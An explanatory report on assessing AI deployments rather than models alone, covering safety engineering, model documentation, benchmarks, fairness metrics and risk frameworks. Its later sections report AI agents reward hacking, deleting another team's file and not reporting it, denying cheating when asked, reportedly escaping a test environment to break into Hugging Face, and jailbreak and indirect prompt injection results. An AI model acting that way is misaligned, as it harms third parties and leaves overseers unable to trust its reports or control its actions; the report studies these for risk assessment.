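# Assessing deployment context and organisational risk in AI systems

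## What does it mean to assess a deployment and not just a model?

Most assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) look at the trained model inside a product. Developers run it on test questions, count its errors, probe it for dangerous output and publish the scores. A deployment assessment also covers the organisation that uses the model, the staff who read its output, the rules they follow and the people their decisions affect. The approach borrows from sociological research on how people take up new technology and from safety engineering, which studies accidents in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants.

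A *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any particular use. A *deployed system* is the model together with the software, people, rules and procedures through which it affects anyone. Suppose a city benefits office buys software that scores each claim for likely fraud. The model produces the score. The deployed system also includes the screen that displays it, the rule for freezing payments above a certain score, the caseworker, and the desk that hears appeals. The firm that built the software is the *provider* and the benefits office is the *deployer*, though an office that built its own tool would be both. The *deployment context* is everything around the system in that one place, including tasks, workflow, staff, incentives, rules and affected people. A second office with the same software but half the caseworkers has a different context,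 and perhaps a different *organisational risk*, which is the chance of harm from how an organisation decides, staffs, supervises and corrects its use of a system.

European law uses similar terms more narrowly. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" much more broadly, to include procurement, review procedures, incentives and workplace beliefs as well as the code. Two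 people can therefore both report that they have assessed "the AI system" when one of them examined only the software.

### What there is to assess

The possible objects of assessment run outward from the data. For the benefits office they might look like this:

| Object | A question about the benefits office | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Do past claims labelled "fraud" include honest mistakes? | Provider |
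| Model | How often does the model flag an honest claim in testing? | Provider |
| Software system | Does each score reach the right file, with its warnings attached? | Provider and deployer |
| Use by people | Do caseworkers check a high score or freeze the payment at once? | Deployer |
| Organisation | Do management targets leave enough time to read a file? | Deployer |
| Wider institutions | Can a claimant get a wrong decision reversed before the rent is due? | Courts, regulators, claimants |

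*Artefact-level assessment* examines the dataset and the model through tests or documentation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts common methods by how distant the effects they measure are. Benchmarking, which runs a model on a fixed set of tasks, measures immediate outputs. Programme evaluation, the kind of study used to judge whether a policy worked, measures longer-term consequences and broader social change. Other forms of testing fall in between, and evaluators can do them on a computer, in a laboratory or in the field.

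In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) compares a multinational that has in-house lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform running an off-the-shelf tool. He objects that the EU AI Act puts both in the same risk class. This is an opinion piece with no measurements, but he names three things that no test of the tool could reveal: what the deployer gains from using it, whether anyone can contest its results, and whether the institution would notice a new harm.

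Good measurements exist for one step in the table, from the model to its use by people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten medical scenarios and gave them to 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than the participants using the models.

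In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described the case only partly. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Neither medical exam questions on the same conditions nor trials with simulated patients predicted participants' results well. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

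The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all long since superseded, and the participants were acting out an illness they did not have. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. But finding out whether the gap had closed would still require testing the new model with people.

### Reliable parts and unsafe wholes

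Safety engineers have a more general reason to distrust conclusions about a whole system drawn from one of its parts. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define reliability as the probability that a component satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety concerns *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned have agreed to prevent, such as the wrongful denial of a benefit. Calling a system safe means claiming that it avoids those losses in every state its analysts foresaw. Kroll and colleagues point out that events can refute this claim but never conclusively prove it, and that it holds only relative to the analysts' picture of the system. A component's reliability figure therefore doesn't establish whether the system will avoid losses.

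The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, as Dulac and colleagues recount it. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during descent, they generated spurious signals. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the onboard software shut off the engines and the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software worked. More reliable software would also have shut off the engines, because the designers had failed to consider how the legs and software would interact.

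Organisations can produce the same effect without any software. Dulac and colleagues reproduce an analysis of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In his analysis, separate groups decided on the vessel's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable, each unaware of how its choices affected the others'. A decision could be sensible given what its makers knew and still contribute to the accident. Conversely, an operator who breaks a procedure to avert an accident is unreliable by the engineering definition, but safe.

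Engineers have two established kinds of check, but these don't catch such cases. In *verification*, they check whether the system meets its specification, and in *validation*, whether it fits the need. Kroll and colleagues argue that neither generally captures how the assembled system will behave in real use, because both depend on somebody having anticipated the conditions.

In the benefits office, verification might confirm that the software computes its scores as documented and stays within its promised error rate. Validation might confirm that managers wanted a fraud score and can use one. Meanwhile the office freezes payment on every high score, which protects public money, and allows three months for appeals, which lets the appeals desk do careful work. An honest claimant whom the model flags within its permitted error rate then goes three months without income. Every part has met its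 specification. (A validation exercise that followed real claims through the real office would probably have found this out. Schwartz and colleagues do list validation among the methods that can run in the field, so some of the dispute is about how far practitioners bother to take it.)

Safety scientists call safety an *emergent* property, meaning that it depends on how parts interact and is easier to describe for the whole system than part by part. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An inspector can learn how reliable the valve is by examining it alone, but whether the plant is acceptably safe depends on what the valve does in relation to the other equipment and often to the plant's surroundings.

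The argument shows that good component tests cannot establish safety, but it does not show that a bad component is harmless until some organisation misuses it. Its proponents don't always dwell on this limit, though Kroll and colleagues do call properties such as robustness necessary for responsible design. A model that would give any member of the public a workable recipe for a pathogen brings that hazard into every deployment with open access, however well the deployer trains its staff.

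### The framing trap and the portability trap

Computer scientists have habits that make the larger system hard to see. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five of these habits, or "traps", in research on fair machine learning, and two of them apply directly to deployment.

The *framing trap* is to analyse too small a part of a system to guarantee the outcome one wants. Selbst and colleagues give the example of risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may promise that, at given score thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. But the score goes to a judge as a recommendation. If the judge follows it only some of the time, the thresholds actually applied differ from the developer's, and the guarantee weakens. If the judge departs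 from it more readily for some defendants than for others, the guarantee may be meaningless. To support the guarantee, the analysis would have to model how the judge uses the scores.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used risk scores at sentencing. Virginia introduced the scores in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. The scores influenced judges. Offenders just inside the cutoff for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it. Yet fewer than half of those recommended for diversion were diverted, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

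Age explained much of this. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool scored young defendants as high-risk, while judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would happen if judges followed the tool strictly, and found less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. It isn't obvious that the judges were wrong. But an assessor who had studied only the score's accuracy would have wrongly predicted the tool's effect on sentencing in Virginia, because judges did not always follow it.

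Selbst and colleagues use the term *portability trap* for moving a tool built for one social setting into another without asking what it relied on in the first. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse because the same kind of classifier can predict loan defaults, reoffending or job performance. Technical methods for transferring models between settings represent a change of context as a shift in the statistical relation between inputs and outcomes, which Selbst and colleagues consider too limited a description. For instance, people in one court district may have a different idea of fairness from people in another, and that difference may not appear in the data.

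When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it argued to regulators, according to Kroll and colleagues, that the subsystem's successful performance in the KC-46, a military tanker aircraft, was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and pilots were not told about the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. The tanker's record showed only how the subsystem performed in the tanker. A provider that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of deployers invites the same inference from one setting to another each time it cites a test score.

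### Harmful deployments and stalled ones

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI as organisations now use it. Kroll and colleagues draw on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which, they say, people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They see the same preconditions in the AI industry, sort them into six recurring patterns, and conclude that safety engineering should include incentives, communication and authority.

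Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) argue in *Beyond Model Readiness* that many public-sector systems work in testing but then stall because the institution meant to use them lacks the approvals, data arrangements, qualified staff, continuing budget or legal clarity for a wider rollout. They therefore propose to assess the institution along five dimensions for a particular system at a particular scale.

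Legara and colleagues draw their evidence from two anonymised projects in one national school system. The first estimates children's body measurements from photographs, so that staff can refer those who may need help. Its developers had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months more because they had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. The second project looks for signs of early learning difficulty in recordings of children reading aloud, and was still in a limited pilot when the paper was written. Legara and colleagues say that two such cases do not validate a general measuring instrument.

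The two papers address different failures. In a *harmful deployment*, the system is used and people suffer losses. In a *stalled deployment*, the system never gets past its trial, so the public pays for it and receives little or none of the benefit. The same gap in an organisation can lead to either. For example, a school may have no specialist to see the children whom a screening tool flags. The project stalls if a reviewer notices this in time, but otherwise the tool goes live and a child gets a worrying label and no help.

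For that reason, not every stall should count as a failure. The team behind the photographic tool deliberately held off on a faster rollout because its training data still covered too narrow a range of settings, which looks more like a working safeguard. An institution that judged itself by the share of pilots it brought to scale would have a reason to remove such safeguards. Virginia's risk scores don't fit either category well. The courts adopted them, but judges appeared to use them less over time, and public safety did not detectably improve.

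## What do documentation and model evaluations tell a deployer?

If the benefits office asks for all the documentation on its fraud-scoring software, the provider may send descriptions of the training data and the model, along with some test results. The provider will have written most of this before it had heard of the office, so the documents can't cover the office's caseworkers or appeals desk. But they may be the only evidence the office can get about parts of the system it can't inspect.

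### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A *datasheet* documents a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A *model card* documents a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages, with performance figures broken down by groups of people and by conditions. These are the original headings:

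| Instrument | Heading | Does it touch on use? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation | Partly: the task the creators had in mind |
| Datasheet | Composition | No |
| Datasheet | Collection process | Partly: any study of the impact on the people in the data |
| Datasheet | Preprocessing/cleaning/labeling | No |
| Datasheet | **Uses** | **Yes: past uses, possible uses, tasks to avoid** |
| Datasheet | Distribution | Partly: licences and terms of use |
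| Datasheet | Maintenance | No |
| Model card | Model Details | Partly: licence |
| Model card | **Intended Use** | **Yes: intended uses and users, uses out of scope** |
| Model card | Factors | Partly: groups, equipment and surroundings that alter performance |
| Model card | Metrics | Partly: decision thresholds and the reasons for them |
| Model card | Evaluation Data | No |
| Model card | Training Data | No |
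| Model card | Quantitative Analyses | No |
| Model card | **Ethical Considerations** | **Yes: risks in use, especially fraught use cases** |
| Model card | Caveats and Recommendations | Partly: further advice on use |

The entries on use mostly concern the task. Under "Uses", a dataset's creators describe whether the way they collected the data could lead to unfair treatment later, and what a future user could do about it. The benefits office might learn from a good answer that past fraud investigators had concentrated on one district, but it would not learn how many files a caseworker must close in a day.

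A model card can address the deploying organisation more directly. One of the two example cards by Mitchell and colleagues is for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and it includes the condition that the model is not intended for fully automated moderation. The deployer therefore needs human moderators. But a platform with one moderator for a million comments could claim to meet this condition, and nothing in the card settles whether it does.

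Gebru and colleagues write that creators cannot anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset, and that a datasheet does not verify what the dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues write that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing. While drafting their datasheet questions, Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones when these were grouped in a separate section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

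*System cards* cover more of the product. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product. A typical card describes the system's intended use, model, data, evaluation results and known limitations. Meta has published 22 of them on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as feed ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards with their frontier models, and Microsoft publishes similar "transparency notes", but there is no common format. The "system" in these documents is the provider's product, including its filters and tools but not a customer's staff, so a system card for the fraud software would still leave out most of the deployed system.

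### How fully developers complete them

The best-known count of what model cards contain is now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, in October 2022, using keywords to find each section. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% on risks and limitations, and 15% on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Only 8% of "Uses" sections mentioned misapplications, such as using the model for high-stakes decisions.

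A completed section of a model card may also contain nothing specific to the model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that 14% of the 450,000 cards in a July 2024 snapshot discussed risks. Of those, 96% repeated text word for word from an initial set of 2,672 cards. Some repetition is reasonable, since an adapted model inherits many of the original's flaws, but a deployer learns little about the particular model from copied text.

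Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards on the same site, together with the documents for five frontier models. More than 90% of the cards described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Roughly 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% listed out-of-scope uses, often in a line or two. The researchers counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, so a procurement officer comparing products on usage would first have to locate the relevant section in each product's documentation.

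By 2026 the most popular models nearly all had cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January. These are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Of the 500, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use. (The 75% is not comparable with the 17% from 2022, because that covered every card on the site and the two teams searched for different things.)

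Chae and colleagues argue that these cards don't give people who build on the models the information they need. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they tested it, what went wrong or when its safeguards failed. They also rarely disclose which other models were used to develop it, for example by generating its training data. A downstream user therefore can't tell where the model's refusal behaviour came from, or whether it has inherited a known fault. Among the 500, the number of downloads had practically no relation to the depth of the documentation. This is a position paper, and it measures depth by counting keywords, so a long list of vague warnings would score well. If anything, this would make the documentation look better than it is.

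The evidence on datasets is less consistent. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that "Uses" was the most complete section and that the sections on collecting and processing data were the least complete. Rao and colleagues cite another analysis that found nearly the opposite, with creators describing their data well but giving minimal attention to appropriate use. The result may depend on the repository and on whether a sentence naming a suitable task counts as completing the "Uses" section.

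Information that deployers would need after launch is scarcer. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten model cards, half of them chosen from cards that earlier studies had praised. All ten described the quality of the data or the evaluation, but none explained how anyone would keep checking the model's accuracy once it was in use, even though many of the guidelines call for this. The sample is small, but the omission makes sense because the provider of a downloadable model has no access to the places where it runs.

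Better documents might change some decisions. Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts risk reports, organised by use, from existing model cards and 649 real incidents. They asked 50 developers to argue for adopting a model in a high-risk hiring application, and 74% preferred the tool's report to an ordinary model card for this task. In a second study, developers, designers and media professionals reasoned more carefully when they used the new reports to choose between two models. Neither study observed participants making decisions in an actual deployment.

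### Benchmarks, fairness metrics and red-teaming

A *benchmark* lets a buyer compare models on the same questions, and a model that fails at simple versions of a job is unlikely to manage the real one. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, treats benchmarks as a starting point and warns that a model with strong scores may still fail once deployers connect it to their own data, filters and workflows. The guide also describes how the same fault can have different consequences in different systems. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself, may go on to pay the refund.

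Scores can also be misleading about the model itself. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent completes a test using information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, evaluators may have left the answer to a programming problem where the agent can find it. NIST concludes that such cheating is already a problem for evaluators and may get worse as models improve. Even without cheating, a score can fail to predict results with people, as Bean and colleagues found when they compared medical exam questions with conversations.

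*Fairness metrics* compare a model's errors across groups. For the fraud score, four rates matter:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of honest claims that the model flags.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged claims that are honest.
- The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent.

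Several definitions of fairness require one or more error rates to be equal across groups. *Equality of opportunity* requires equal false negative rates, and *equality of odds* requires equal false positive rates as well.

In an invented example, a model screens 1,000 claims from each of two districts, with 100 fraudulent claims in the first and 20 in the second. It misses 20% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims in both districts, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly. It correctly flags 80 claims and wrongly flags 45 in the first district, compared with 16 and 49 in the second. Honest claims therefore make up 36% of those flagged in the first district and 75% in the second.

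Whether this is unfair depends a good deal on what the office does next. If a caseworker reads each flagged file before acting, a false flag mainly takes up the caseworker's time. If the office freezes every flagged payment, 94 honest people lose their income for a while, and a flag in the second district is wrong three times out of four. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who run a surveillance system may care most about missed targets, while the people being watched may care most about false alarms. They recommend publishing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritised. The deployer still has to decide which errors it can tolerate, and the metrics do not measure whether people in both districts can use the appeals process equally well.

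In *red-teaming*, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants in a November 2026 contest made 5.7 million attempts. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. If every attempt against a model had the same independent chance of success, which is a crude assumption, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 6% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and a 91% chance of breaking Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. After 300 tries, the chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra would be about 59%.

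Contests of this sort can show that an attack works, but they can't show that no attack does. The deployer must also work out who would attack and how. In the benefits office, only caseworkers type into the system, but a claimant could hide instructions in an uploaded document, an attack called *indirect prompt injection*. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page describes a trial in which 464 people aimed more than 272,000 such attacks at 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. The damage a successful attack could do in the office depends on whether the software can release payments or only display a score.

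Most published testing still concentrates on the model. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sorted existing safety evaluations into three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and what it does to wider institutions and society. They found that the great majority were at the first level. Singapore AISI still wrote in July 2026 that a large share of evaluation research had focused on models. The standards for good documentation lean the same way. Mamirov and colleagues devised a 100-point scheme for scoring a provider's disclosures, and it gives 45 points to critical risks and safety evaluation, 10 to intended use, and none to how a customer should staff or supervise the system. (Field testing would fill part of the gap, but somebody has to arrange it in each setting.)

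### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours. Epic, whose health-record software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

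*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, a university health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), including 843 with sepsis, but missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Clinicians responding to every flag would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis.

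Doctors would also have already recognised many of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. It identified only 183 people with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged. For a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts, that figure is probably more useful than the AUC. No model card could have supplied it, because it depends on how quickly that hospital's doctors notice sepsis unaided. The burden on staff also depends on local conditions, such as the alert threshold, the number of nurses and the number of other alarms they answer.

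Better documentation would still have helped. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis in its development data, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A hospital that knew this would have had reason to doubt the advertised accuracy. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals do before they start using the model. If so, the published accuracy did not predict how the model would perform before tuning, and the figure alone did not show hospitals that tuning was needed.

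Epic later overhauled the model. Casey Ross reported in the medical news outlet STAT in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The figures from Michigan therefore describe the original version and can't be used to judge the one Epic sells today. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the original version at the same health system. When it excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model's accuracy fell to about the level of chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from data that existed because clinicians already suspected sepsis.

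People often cite the case as a lesson about context, and it is one, but the problem came to light when people outside the vendor measured the model's accuracy. The model would have predicted poorly even in a hospital with excellent staffing and a committed safety committee.

### Hazards that travel with the model

That is one reason why many policymakers want to concentrate on models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out their case, although the essay itself leans against this approach. Measures taken when a developer trains or releases a model can reduce misuse in every later application. Some outputs are harmful whoever requests them, and the developer is best placed to prevent those. Fixing a fault in the model also takes less effort overall, because the provider can do it once, while thousands of deployers would each have to work around it,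 many of them small organisations with no engineers.

The differences between models are too large for a deployer to ignore. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, a behaviour known as *reward hacking*. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 this figure ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes one of the incidents. An agent assigned to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

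Suppose an office gave such agents 1,000 tasks and the test rates carried over. One model would cheat in 8 of them and the other in 628. If human reviewers caught 90% of these cases, they would miss about one with the first model and 63 with the second. To miss only one with the second model, they would have to catch more than 99.8%. For this hazard, choosing the model that cheats less would help more than almost any improvement in supervision.

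Deployers cannot rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most did not admit it when the testers asked. Cheating can also harm people who did not deploy the agent. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) says that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face could not have prevented this by training its staff to supervise those agents.

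It is uncertain how far the test rates carry over to deployment. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios resemble their own work. A given model's rate can also change with what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

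Deployment decisions determine whether agents share a record of one another's work and whether anyone removes the cheats from it. A deployer could pick the best model on the tracker and then arrange its agents in a way that brings out the behaviour it chose that model to avoid. The Knight essay gives a similar example of chatbots whose safety training holds up in short conversations but weakens in long ones. It concludes that even well-executed model evaluations cannot by themselves prevent harm in use. That seems right, and it is compatible with the other side's case for testing models. The two sides disagree about where to direct additional effort and new legal duties, and the answer differs from one hazard to another.

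A deployer cannot fix some risks. It usually cannot retrain a rented model, so it can't remove a tendency to cheat, a weakness to hidden instructions or a bias learned from mislabelled data. It can only contain these problems by withholding permissions or checking the output, or else buy something different. It also can't reconstruct a history that the provider has not disclosed, such as which other models generated the training data. If a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, one deployer's precautions protect nobody when the same model is openly available elsewhere. In Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse, the estimated chance that a single attempt would break them was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The problem is worse with an open-weight model because, as Chae and colleagues note, even the original developer often has no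 practical way to detect or stop what people do with the copies.

For risks of this kind the deployer depends on the provider and on outside testers, and its own decision is mostly whether to use the model at all. For the others, the benefits office can take from each instrument roughly the following:

| Instrument | What it can answer | What it leaves open for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
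| Datasheet | Where the past claims came from, who labelled them, and which tasks the data do not suit | Whether this year's claimants resemble those in the data |
| Model card | What the developers built the score for, and how accurate it was for different groups | Whether caseworkers will use it for that purpose, and who will notice if accuracy drops |
| System card | How the finished product performed in the provider's tests, with its filters and tools in place | Whether the office's settings and workload match the tested ones |
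| Benchmark | How the model compares with rivals on identical tasks | Whether success on those tasks predicts correct decisions on real claims |
| Fairness metrics | How errors fall on different groups at a given threshold | What each error costs a claimant, and whether all groups can get it reversed |
| Red-teaming | Which attacks succeeded, and how often | Who has a motive to attack the office, and what a successful attack could reach |

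## How far do risk-management frameworks and laws reach into the deploying organisation?

Model cards and benchmarks leave out the benefits office's appeals desk, its caseworkers' targets and its budget. Risk-management frameworks and laws generally address deployers as well as datasets, models and developers. NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the UK government and the EU all place expectations on deployers, but how much a deployer has to do to meet them varies.

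Sometimes the office needs only a *policy*, such as a written rule that caseworkers must check every high score. In other cases it needs a *record*, such as a log of who checked which score and when. *Capacity* is harder to prove with paperwork, because the office would have to show that it employs enough trained caseworkers, that they can overrule the score, and that next year's budget still pays for them.

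### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to aim at, under four functions. Under *Govern*, the organisation sets up its policies, roles, training and culture. Under *Map*, it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it may affect, and should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *Manage* covers the response to the risks, which may mean switching the system off. NIST writes that *Govern* is for organisations "designing, developing, deploying, evaluating, or acquiring AI systems", which includes an office that buys its software.

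These are some of the outcomes that bear most directly on a deployer:

| Outcome | What the deployer should have | Policy, record or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of its AI systems, with resources to match its risk priorities | Capacity, for the inventory |
| Govern 2.1 | Documented roles and lines of communication | Record |
| Govern 2.2 | Risk-management training for staff and partners | Capacity |
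| Govern 3.2 | Policies that define who oversees AI systems, and how | Policy |
| Govern 6.2 | Contingency processes for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers | Policy |
| Map 3.5 | Human oversight processes that it has defined, assessed and documented | Record |
| Measure 2.3 | Measured performance in conditions similar to the deployment setting | Record |
| Measure 3.3 | A way for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes | Policy, and some capacity to run it |
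| Manage 2.1 | Consideration of the resources needed, and of alternatives that do not use AI | None specified |
| Manage 2.4 | Means of deactivating a misbehaving system, and people assigned to do it | Capacity |

Of the 72 outcomes, 37 involve writing something down. Three mention resources in the sense of staff, money or time, but NIST expects the organisation to provide them in only one, Govern 1.6, where they are for the list of its AI systems. The heading above Govern 2.1 goes further by describing teams and individuals as "empowered, responsible, and trained". But the outcomes beneath it concern documented roles, training and executive responsibility, and an office could achieve all of them without letting a caseworker overrule a score. None of the 72 outcomes mentions workload or staff incentives.

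An office that took the framework seriously might still discover its three-month appeals queue. It would include complaints and appeals when it evaluates the system under Measure 3.3, and a conscientious assessor might time the caseworkers under Map 3.5. However, NIST says the actions are not a checklist and lets each organisation choose among them according to its resources. A poorly funded office can therefore drop the outcomes it most needs and still truthfully report that it uses the framework.

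NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as the framework's opening page now notes. The instruction isn't aimed at deployers, but it may affect them because the outcome on oversight roles (Govern 3.2) is in the category on workforce diversity and will have to be moved if that category is removed.

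### The ISO standards

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for those that provide or use AI systems, but not against NIST's framework. The standard sets requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and corrections through which an organisation runs its work on AI. It overlaps a good deal with NIST's framework. When NIST compared its framework with the final draft of 42001, for example, it matched the framework's outcome on periodic review with ISO's clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment.

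The ISO standard sets firmer requirements for capacity. Clause 7.1 requires the organisation to determine and provide the resources its management system needs. Clause 7.2 requires it to determine what competence its people need, make sure they have it, and keep evidence. An annex of controls adds a process for reporting concerns, documentation of the people and skills involved, and processes for responsible use. An outside auditor examines all of this for certification.

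The auditor, though, examines the management system, not the casework. The benefits office could pay for a full-time compliance manager and a thorough annual review, satisfy clause 7.1, and still have too few people reading files. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a buyer or regulator needs to read the scope printed on the certificate. The organisation may also omit annex controls if it justifies doing so.

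ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible for it, who should approve the result, and what to record about intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the deployment environment and the people affected. Deployers can use it as readily as developers. An organisation that follows it produces a record of its assessment, but cannot pass or fail, because the standard contains only recommendations.

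### The UK toolkit

Of the voluntary texts, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) comes closest to addressing money. It contains a long list of questions for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. One set concerns the people responsible for managing the risks: "Do they have the right level of authority, human resource and budget?" Others concern the cost of scaling up after a pilot, whistleblowing, incident plans, and whether people with vulnerabilities can obtain redress. If the system relies on a human reviewer, the team must also consider whether that person has the necessary expertise and information, and what training or extra resources they need.

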